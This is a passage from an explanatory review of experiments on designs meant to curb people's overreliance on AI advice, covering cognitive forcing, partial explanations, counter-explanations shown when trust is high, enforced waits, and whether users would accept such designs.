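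The researchers describe a trade-off in which people liked the most effective designs least. On average, this dislike was mild. People rated their wish to use the system frequently at 3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 with immediate suggestions, a difference that was not statistically significant, but they found the forcing designs significantly more complex. The clearest dislike came from the half with a higher need for cognition, who benefited most from forcing but rated both their trust and their wish to use the system lower with it.

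Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on these judgements, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can overload people and make their work worse.

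### Leaving part of the explanation out

A milder form of forcing gives people part of an explanation and leaves them to complete it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) describes two experiments on this, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network where every link had a length, and another in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

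People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with partial explanations than with none, and fewer still with full explanations. This counts against the idea behind the design, that people need a gap to fill before they will think, because partial explanations should then have worked better than full ones. The results fit the cost-benefit account from the maze experiments better, since leaving out part of a useful explanation makes the answer harder to check. Similarly, when Bo and colleagues withheld the final step of a calculation, people spent their effort working out the advice instead of judging it.

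Partial explanations might still do less harm than full ones on tasks like the LSAT, where a full argument for a wrong answer can mislead people. Neither experiment tested a task of that kind.

### Stepping in only when trust is high

Forcing users to reason first takes time on every question, including the many that the AI gets right. *Adjust for Trust* describes experiments that used this approach only when people seemed to trust the AI too much.

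Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, answered again, learned the right answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The AI was right on 64% or 71% of the problems, depending on the experiment.

Trust predicted how people treated the next piece of advice. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when their trust was higher.

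The researchers then changed what the AI showed when a person's last trust rating was 9 or 10. One change added a counter-explanation, which gave a reason or two why the answer might be wrong but did not withdraw it. Depending on the task, this cut overreliance at those moments by 10% to 23% and raised the accuracy of final decisions by 8% to 20%. The combined rate of overreliance and underreliance fell further, by 19% to 36%, so in at least some tasks people also rejected fewer right answers, which would not happen if they had only become more suspicious of the AI.

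Counter-explanations helped less when everyone saw them on every question. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse with these constant counter-explanations than with none. Perhaps people stop reading counter-explanations that always appear, just as they may stop noticing a standard disclaimer. The two-sided explanations in earlier experiments also appeared every time and mostly just reduced agreement.

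Another change made people with high trust wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before they could answer. This also reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in the one science task where the researchers tried it. A ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking made little difference for people with low trust. A supporting explanation helped them more, and they rejected fewer right answers.

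The approach also worked with a real language model, a small version of Llama. Among people with high trust, overreliance fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from earlier questions, but none correlated with people's own ratings at more than about 0.5, so a chatbot would have to keep asking its users how much they trust it.

The results call for caution for two more reasons. Most of the comparisons include only moments when people reported high or low trust, and the changes could affect who reported such trust. A counter-explanation that lowered some people's trust would remove them from later comparisons, leaving a different mix of people in each group. Participants also learned the right answer after every problem, which chatbot users rarely do.

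### Better reasoning or just more time

Slowing people down seems to account for some of the benefit. The 30-second wait in the meal experiment gave people nothing to do, yet its results did not differ significantly from those of the design that made them answer first. The experiment was too small to rule out a real difference, though, because each of the 199 participants tried only two designs. The ten-second pause also gave people no new information. People may have used the time to think, which is the purpose of these designs, but none of these results shows what they thought about.

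There is much less evidence on whether the designs improve people's reasoning when they work without the AI. The experiments on forcing, partial explanations and trust all measured decisions people made with the AI's advice available. Among the studies discussed here, only those on contrastive explanations and on news measured unaided skill, and their results were mixed.

The news study suggests that answering first may not be enough. Its participants judged every item alone before discussing it, as in the "update" design, and they also learned the chatbot's view of each item and the reasons for it. They still showed no lasting improvement. Making people commit to an answer ensures that they consider the problem once, but not that they work out why they were wrong. They can switch to the chatbot's answer instead, as most of those who were wrong did.

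Researchers could find out whether asking users questions or making them reason first builds skill by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that gives answers, one that asks questions, or practice with no chatbot, then testing everyone without a chatbot some weeks later. The test would need enough real and fake news items to measure how well people tell them apart. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a guide for designers, recommends putting questions beside AI answers, but notes that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises testing them on a system's actual users.

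### Whether people would choose to use them

Buçinca and colleagues expect people to resist systems that force them to think. They cite an experiment in which students learned more from active teaching but preferred passive lessons and thought the passive lessons had taught them more. If people judge a design by how much they feel they are learning, they may abandon the designs that teach them most.

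Of the three forcing designs, the on-demand button is the easiest for users to accept, because they can have the answer whenever they want it. But it would add little to a chatbot, because someone who types a question has already asked for the answer, often without trying to work it out first. The other two designs would change how people use a chatbot more, but would be easier to avoid. A chatbot user who faces a 30-second wait can open a competing product, while crowd workers in an experiment have to sit through it.

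A school or hospital is in a better position, because it can choose the tool and require people to answer first, though students or staff may still type a token answer to get the AI's advice. Individuals have the most reason to accept the extra work when they want to learn something, and little reason when they only need a fact. A chatbot could let them choose whether to answer first, but this relies on people noticing when they are losing a skill they want to keep, and many participants in the news study believed they were learning.
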